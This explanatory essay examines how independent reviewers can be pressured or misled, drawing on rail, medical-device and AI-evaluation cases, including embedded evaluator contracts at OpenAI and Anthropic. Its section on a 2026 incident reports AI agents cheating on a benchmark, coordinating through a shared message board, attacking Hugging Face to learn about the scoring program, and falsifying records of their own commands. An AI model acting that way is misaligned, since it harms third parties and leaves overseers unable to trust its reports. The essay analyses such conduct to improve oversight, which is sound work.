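The Cambrian Coast line had no lineside signals. A computer sent each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits by radio. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how the speed limits disappeared.

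1. The radio computer restarted automatically late the previous evening, which erased the temporary restrictions from its memory.
2. A second computer should have sent them again, but the part of its program that did this had stopped, probably because of corrupted data.
3. Signallers compared the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before allowing trains to run.
4. The same part of the program was supposed to update their screen. Because it had stopped, the screen still showed the old restrictions, with green flags to indicate that all was well.

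The designers had relied on the signallers' check to reach safety integrity level 4, the highest, because the second computer was designed only for level 2. This would have worked if the upload and the screen failed independently. For example, if each failed once in 1,000 restarts, both would then fail together once in a million. But both depended on the same program, so they could fail together once in 1,000 restarts.

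Ansaldo STS, the supplier, had based this part of the system on one it was developing for a French high-speed line. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version, so it recorded a concern in its most serious category and asked for the missing report.

Ansaldo replied that the French railway, SNCF, had not required a separate safety case for the product. Ansaldo instead sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French system. That review had raised five issues relevant to the product, and SNCF's project had closed them all. Lloyd's Register Rail concluded that somebody had independently assessed the French version, so it closed its own concern.

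But the French line wasn't yet in service. Before it opened, engineers there changed the radio computer so that it kept temporary restrictions through a restart. After that, only the Cambrian version still needed the signallers' check. Neither Network Rail, which owned the Cambrian line, nor the assessor knew about the change.

RAIB found nothing to suggest capture, though its investigations don't assign blame. Concealment doesn't explain the failure either, because Ansaldo hadn't noticed that its system had a single point of failure. The assessor asked the right question but accepted a document that addressed a slightly different one. Its instructions also didn't include a critical examination of the detailed software requirements, and Network Rail probably lacked the experience to do this itself.

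If Lloyd's Register Rail had left its concern open, Network Rail's review panel would have seen more clearly that the safety case was missing and might have asked for more evidence. RAIB reminded assessors to check how thorough another body's review was, and which stage of a project it covered, before relying on it.

The regulator's follow-up took years. Stewart (2023), of the Office of Rail and Road, reported that the recommendation to improve Network Rail's role as a client was closed. More than six years after the incident, Stewart (2024) reported that two others were closed, including the one for a technical fix on the Cambrian lines.

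An AI reviewer can easily make the assessor's mistake. If another team reviewed version 3 of Tern's model and found no loop, the reviewer of version 4 would need to know whether Tern has changed the architecture since, and whether the first team read the code or only tested the model's answers.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland, as PIP's notified body under EU law, assessed its quality system and implant design. French health inspectors, not TÜV, exposed the fraud in 2010.

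PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that his staff hid evidence from the auditors. In 2013, a French court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2006, always with advance notice, according to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice in the Schmitt case. During that period it didn't inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested.

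Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV should have done more. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim against TÜV. French courts issued conflicting decisions for several years before the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

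Concealment was clearly the main cause. TÜV earned fees from PIP, which gave it a possible motive for leniency, but a motive and a finding of negligence don't establish capture. Announced visits were normal practice, and the law had not clearly required unannounced ones.

A surprise visit might have caught PIP with the wrong silicone. Comparing its invoices with its output would probably have been even more effective. If PIP had made 100,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each, it should have bought about 30 tonnes of the approved material. Invoices for only five tonnes would have suggested that it was using something else. Besides requiring surprise visits, the EU's 2017 regulation lets auditors of the riskiest devices check, where appropriate, that the quantities of important materials match the number of finished products.

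A similar comparison could help with AI. A developer can leave a training run out of the records it gives a reviewer, but the run still uses chips and electricity. If Tern's disclosed runs accounted for only 60% of its computing, the reviewer could ask what the other 40% was used for. Some would have served customers, and the rest might have run harmless experiments, but Tern would have to give an answer that someone could check.

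### Failures in reviewing device software

The PIP scandal involved silicone, so it shows how an auditor can miss a fraud but provides little evidence of how well notified bodies review code. Well-documented failures of third-party review of device software are much harder to find, perhaps partly because such reviews are confidential. When a software fault leads to a recall, the public usually learns what the device did wrong but not whether an outside assessor had examined that part of the program.

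The best-known software accidents in medicine happened without such a review. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that the manufacturer's safety analysis had left out software errors. The FDA had allowed the machine onto the market as equivalent to earlier devices, without examining its code in detail.

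The Therac-25 also resembles the Cambrian case. It reused software from older machines, one of which had hardware safeguards that kept a similar fault from hurting anyone. The Therac-25 relied on software for some of those protections, so the older machine's good safety record was poor evidence that the new one was safe. A competent reviewer could have found this by asking what had kept the older machine safe, but nobody independent was responsible for reviewing the design.

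The FDA lets accredited outside organisations review applications for some lower-risk medical devices. For years it routinely repeated much of their work before deciding, and in 2018 it published a plan to improve their reviews so that it could stop repeating the work. This is indirect evidence that the FDA wasn't satisfied with the quality of the reviews, but it doesn't suggest that the reviewers were captured or that software was the problem.

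### METR's working relationships

Most evidence of capture comes out after an accident, when investigators can read the emails. Unusually, METR described the pressure on its own judgement in the report that the pressure affected. It published this report, the *Frontier Risk Report*, in May 2026 after a pilot assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor changes for accuracy or to add information.

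Any company in METR's pilot could leave without the public being told, at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR allowed this partly to maintain good relationships with the companies, but this option could make the results look better than they should. Suppose ten companies began a review, two had a serious problem, and one of those two left. The share with a serious problem would fall from 20% to 11%, and readers wouldn't know that a company had left. METR doesn't report that any company left its pilot.

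The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. This is a reasonable way to keep a report readable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was relevant, which METR acknowledges was subjective.

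METR writes that its relationships with companies also affected smaller decisions. It needed a relatively strong reason to challenge a redaction, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

Each of these decisions is defensible, because a careful reviewer should leave out a weak and irrelevant claim, whoever it would embarrass. The worry is that all the decisions METR describes favoured the companies. If each close call were equally likely to go either way, ten in a row would favour the developer only about once in 1,000 times (0.5¹⁰). METR doesn't give a count, and it may have made other close calls that went against the companies. To check itself for capture, a reviewer could keep a private log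 of close calls and let an outsider see which way they went.

METR's openness is evidence against capture, since a captured reviewer would have little reason to volunteer any of this. The companies' loss of their right of approval is also evidence against it, because it made the arrangement more independent. In the same month, METR also published its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey. METR seems to feel pressure and sometimes give way to it, but without the lasting bias that would count as capture.

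Disclosing the pressure doesn't remove it, though. In a 2005 experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who didn't, and that the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. METR's situation is different, because no company pays it for a favourable result. But a reader who knows that METR held back some unflattering claims still can't tell what they were.

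METR needs good relationships with the companies because one that felt badly treated could decline to take part next time. A law requiring participation would remove most of that threat. Without one, the companies could agree in advance that METR will name any company that leaves and state how many redactions each requested. METR also wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and the public. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and the terms of that exercise will be better evidence than the pilot of whether this pressure is becoming routine.

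## Embedded evaluators and what they may publish

Even a reviewer who remains independent can leave the public with little more than a conclusion. If Tern cuts the code, the training logs and the number of layers from an engineer's report, readers learn that the engineer found no loop but can't see the evidence for that finding.

The gap between what reviewers know and what the public knows can be especially wide in embedded evaluation, in which outside reviewers work on a developer's premises and in its systems, with access close to an employee's. They can learn far more than a tester with only API access, but nearly all of it is non-public, and their contract determines how much of it they may publish.

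| Term of the contract | What it settles | How it could hide a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which questions the evaluator may answer | The safeguard that failed is out of scope |
| Access | Which models, files and staff the evaluator sees | The developer picks the files |
| Observers | Whether the developer's staff watch the work | Employees say less in front of a colleague |
| Redaction | What the developer may cut | "Non-public" can cover almost all the evidence |
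| Delay | How long the developer can hold up the report | It appears after the decision it might have changed |
| Veto | Whether the developer can stop publication | Nobody hears about a bad result |
| Notice of cuts | Whether the evaluator can say that something is missing | A cut report looks like a complete one |

Giving evaluators the right to publish a notice when a developer cuts material from their report burdens the developer little and helps readers a lot. Suppose ten of 100 reviews find a serious problem, and developers cut the problem from eight of those reports. They also cut harmless secrets from 27 of the other 90. Without notices, 98 reports look reassuring, and 8% of them omit a serious problem. If every cut report must carry a notice, none of the 63 reassuring reports without one omits a serious problem, and readers can focus their suspicion on the 35 with one, of which 23%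 do. If evaluators can also say whether the missing material mattered, readers can tell which of those 35 omit a serious problem.

### Six days at OpenAI

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 led to one of the first investigations of this kind. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another through a shared software store, and turned it into a message board. They eventually attacked Hugging Face, looking for clues about how OpenAI's scoring program worked.

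OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests.

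The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether there was a wider pattern of such incidents, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. Judging whether it could happen again would require answers to most of these omitted questions.

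About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, which the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody could rerun the model with different instructions to see what would have stopped it.

The visit was originally planned for two days, and OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts for it. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to over-represent attackers. The investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the third visit they had 1,196 transcripts, some of which they had already seen, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They traced 100 random messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's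 activity. The extra visits made the report much better, but the investigators had no right to them.

Even in six days, three people could not read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. They found no sign that it had lied to protect its fellow agents, but weren't confident they would have caught it. Another team could check the analysis by repeating it with a different company's model, but they would need the transcripts.

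OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed thirty quotations in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from cuts marked in the text.

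OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They stand by their conclusions, but write that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, much as METR's need for good relationships had affected its Frontier Risk Report.

OpenAI could cut the report and comment on its tone, which raises a fair question about the report's independence. But the published findings are so unflattering that OpenAI plainly didn't remove everything it disliked. The scope seems a bigger limitation than the redactions, because the report describes in detail what the agents did but barely addresses whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

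### What the companies promised

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that drove the attack was a prototype the company never intended to release. A reviewer who tests only finished models just before release would not have seen it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outside testing has to begin much earlier, with access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the incident does support its argument.

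In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, with embedded evaluators as a first step. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

Evaluators set out their own conditions in a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton. At the end of the month, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the promises might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave the findings little weight in their decisions. Apollo proposed that each evaluation should try to verify or refute specific safety claims and publish the result. This would prevent an evaluator from spending four months inside a company and publishing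 only general impressions.

The terms discussed in private negotiations were more restrictive than the speeches suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

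Having legal staff in the room when evaluators talk to engineers would protect secrets, but it would make an engineer less likely to tell an evaluator that the monitoring system was broken all spring. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would also protect secrets, and is easier to defend because evaluators can't forget what they saw at one company while working at another. But few people can do this work, and a ban would make the shortage worse. It would also make it harder for one person to notice that a company's safeguards were much worse than a competitor's.

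### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the government examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and work internally. Each of the four has its own agreement. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

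Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected safety tests, many transcripts |
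| What the developer can cut | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and every result about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | That Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them | How cuts affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

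The most worrying restriction is the ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and if it found that the model was organising attacks on other companies, the public report couldn't include that finding. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also internal-only.

Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to this committee. This protects against managers hiding a bad result, but it doesn't help readers of the published findings.

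Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer's controls.
2. Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. Models haven't attempted it when OpenAI's staff use them.
4. If they did, the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These are close to the premises behind Tern's safety claim, and Apollo will have much of the evidence that Tern's reviewer would need, including training data and records of OpenAI's changes to training. But under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

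That rule has a sensible basis, since an employee can be wrong about what another team does. But it is harder to defend when OpenAI also limits who can talk to evaluators. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list can contact an evaluator, but the evaluator then has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is most likely to deter employees who have something awkward to report. By contrast, METR could contact employees privately when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report in 2025.

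Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, that the industry had no standards yet for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked good evaluators but hasn't kept Altman's promise. That seems right about access, since Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The four agreements differ a lot in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. This may do more for safety than any public report, but Mowshowitz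 reasonably compares it to contract work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speedup would matter for safety because a company whose models build better models could advance faster than anyone can check the results.

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined surveys, staffing, computing power, and test scores for released and unreleased models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

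METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement came from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks.

| Way of measuring the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
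| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for why the result was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

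METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

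METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but much of the reasoning behind them is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, which sounds broader than the "narrow" redactions in its October announcement. Most of the work took place before that announcement, so METR's next report will be a better test of the new terms.

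METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. A similar table for Tern might look like this.

| Evidence the reviewer used | What the report may include | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted plans | Staff noticed 20 out of 20 | Work out how strong the result is |
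| Code that runs the model | "We read it and found no loop" | Decide whether they trust the engineer |
| Training logs | "We relied on non-public records" | Very little |

Readers of Tern's table could check the premise about staff for themselves, but would have to trust the reviewer about the architecture and training. Without the table, they might assume all three conclusions were equally well supported.

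### How far to move on a conclusion alone

METR saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, so the redactions didn't necessarily distort METR's conclusions, but they prevent anyone else from finding METR's mistakes. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's staff survey because it could read the questions, whereas readers can't check METR's work the same way because they can't see the redacted evidence.

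How far a reader should update therefore depends mostly on METR's judgement and the difficulty of the question. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has sped up by at least half. If METR would be four times as likely to report a doubling when progress has sped up that much as when it hasn't, the reader should move to 80%. If the evidence is so ambiguous that the ratio is only 1.5, the reader should move to 60%. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason to choose a ratio towards the lower end.

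Readers may be missing less about the speed-up itself than it seems. After seeing everything, METR gave a range of about 1.3 to 3, which isn't much narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 in the published analysis. The two ranges don't measure quite the same thing, but someone who looked only at the public numbers would reach a similarly imprecise answer. But readers have little to check the 80% guess against, because benchmark scores can't show whether people or AI systems produced the improvement, so that guess should probably change their views less.

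News reports tend to leave out these distinctions. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks and had a wide range.

Amodei had already argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so METR's finding of rapid acceleration supports his position. METR therefore shouldn't get extra credit on the assumption that Anthropic would dislike the conclusion, though the finding fits less well with what Anthropic had written in August.

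### When the secret is the evidence

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that crucial intellectual property, as developers see it, can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. If the overlap is large, redaction removes the most important evidence. In Tern's case, the overlap is complete for one premise, because Tern wants to hide the fact that would prove the architecture safe.

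The overlap depends on the question, though. The Hugging Face investigators asked what some agents had done during one week in July, and a rival learns little about training a model from an agent's message about a stolen password. METR asked how quickly Anthropic makes discoveries, and why. The best evidence for that is presumably a description of the discoveries, or of how Anthropic uses AI to make them, so it isn't surprising that Anthropic cut much more than OpenAI did.

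Anthropic said it aimed its redactions at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information serves its commercial interest, but there is also a decent safety argument for it. If METR is right that AI-driven research is dangerous because it moves too fast, a public guide to doing it would increase the danger. This is a reason to keep some of the material private even for a reader who completely distrusts Anthropic.

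The argument for withholding information is much stronger for methods than for results. A rival might gain a lot from knowing how Anthropic divides research between agents, and much less from knowing that output per researcher rose by 40% (an invented figure). Rivals can still learn from a number that an approach works and is worth copying. In that case, a rounded number or a range might be enough, and the evaluator could say that it had rounded.

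Redactions could also expire. Developers replace their models every few months, so much of what is valuable in October 2026 will be common knowledge by the end of 2027. A contract could require the full evidence to be published after a year, except for any item that the developer persuades an independent party is still dangerous. This would come too late to affect a release, but outsiders could check the evaluator's judgement and take that record into account when reading the next report.

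### What a medical summary has to contain

Medical-device law instead specifies what the public must be told. For a device that needs premarket approval, the FDA must publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind its decision, including harmful effects. The summary typically describes the device, its laboratory tests and its clinical trials, with the number of patients and the results, but manufacturing methods stay secret.

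For implants and the riskiest other medical devices, the EU requires the manufacturer to write a public summary that covers the remaining risks and side effects. The notified body, which has access to the technical documentation, must validate the summary. A manufacturer therefore can't publish a summary that understates the documented risks without getting it past a reviewer who can check it against the documentation.

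Readers of METR's report got its conclusion with much of the best evidence removed. By contrast, an FDA summary for a heart valve leaves out how the valve is made but includes the trial results, so a doctor can disagree with the agency. If 12 of 200 patients had a stroke, the doctor can decide that a 6% risk is too high for a particular patient.

AI developers could publish something similar for many safety claims: the exact claim, the version tested, the number of trials and failures, the problems still open, and what the reviewer asked for and didn't get. A rival couldn't learn how to build the model from any of this. This would work less well for a claim about research speed, because a measurement of Anthropic's research can reveal something about how Anthropic does it, whereas a trial result reveals little about how to make a valve. A legal minimum would still help there, since a developer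 could no longer treat disclosure of every non-public fact as optional.

### A second reviewer with the full file

When evidence can't be made public, a second reviewer could read the unredacted file and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports the first reviewer's conclusion and whether the redactions mislead readers.

METR has already done something like this for Anthropic's own redactions. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of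 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic uses an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Nobody could have discovered the mismatch in wording from the public report, and METR could disclose it without publishing the evidence.

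No one has yet done the same for METR. A second reviewer would be most useful if they were likely to catch errors METR had missed. Suppose there is a 15% chance that METR's conclusion is badly wrong. If the second reviewer would catch 60% of such errors and raises no false alarms, their agreement lowers the chance to about 7%. If they share METR's methods and assumptions and would catch only 10%, the chance falls only to about 14%. A statistician with no background in AI safety might therefore be a better choice than another evaluator from the same small community, at least for checking an estimate like the 1.9.

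Anthropic would have reason to object to a second reviewer, because each additional reader could leak the evidence. But the reviewer would need only the evidence file, not access to the whole company, and could read it in a week on Anthropic's premises. Someone other than Anthropic and METR should choose the reviewer. The European Commission may also be able to demand some of the same documents.
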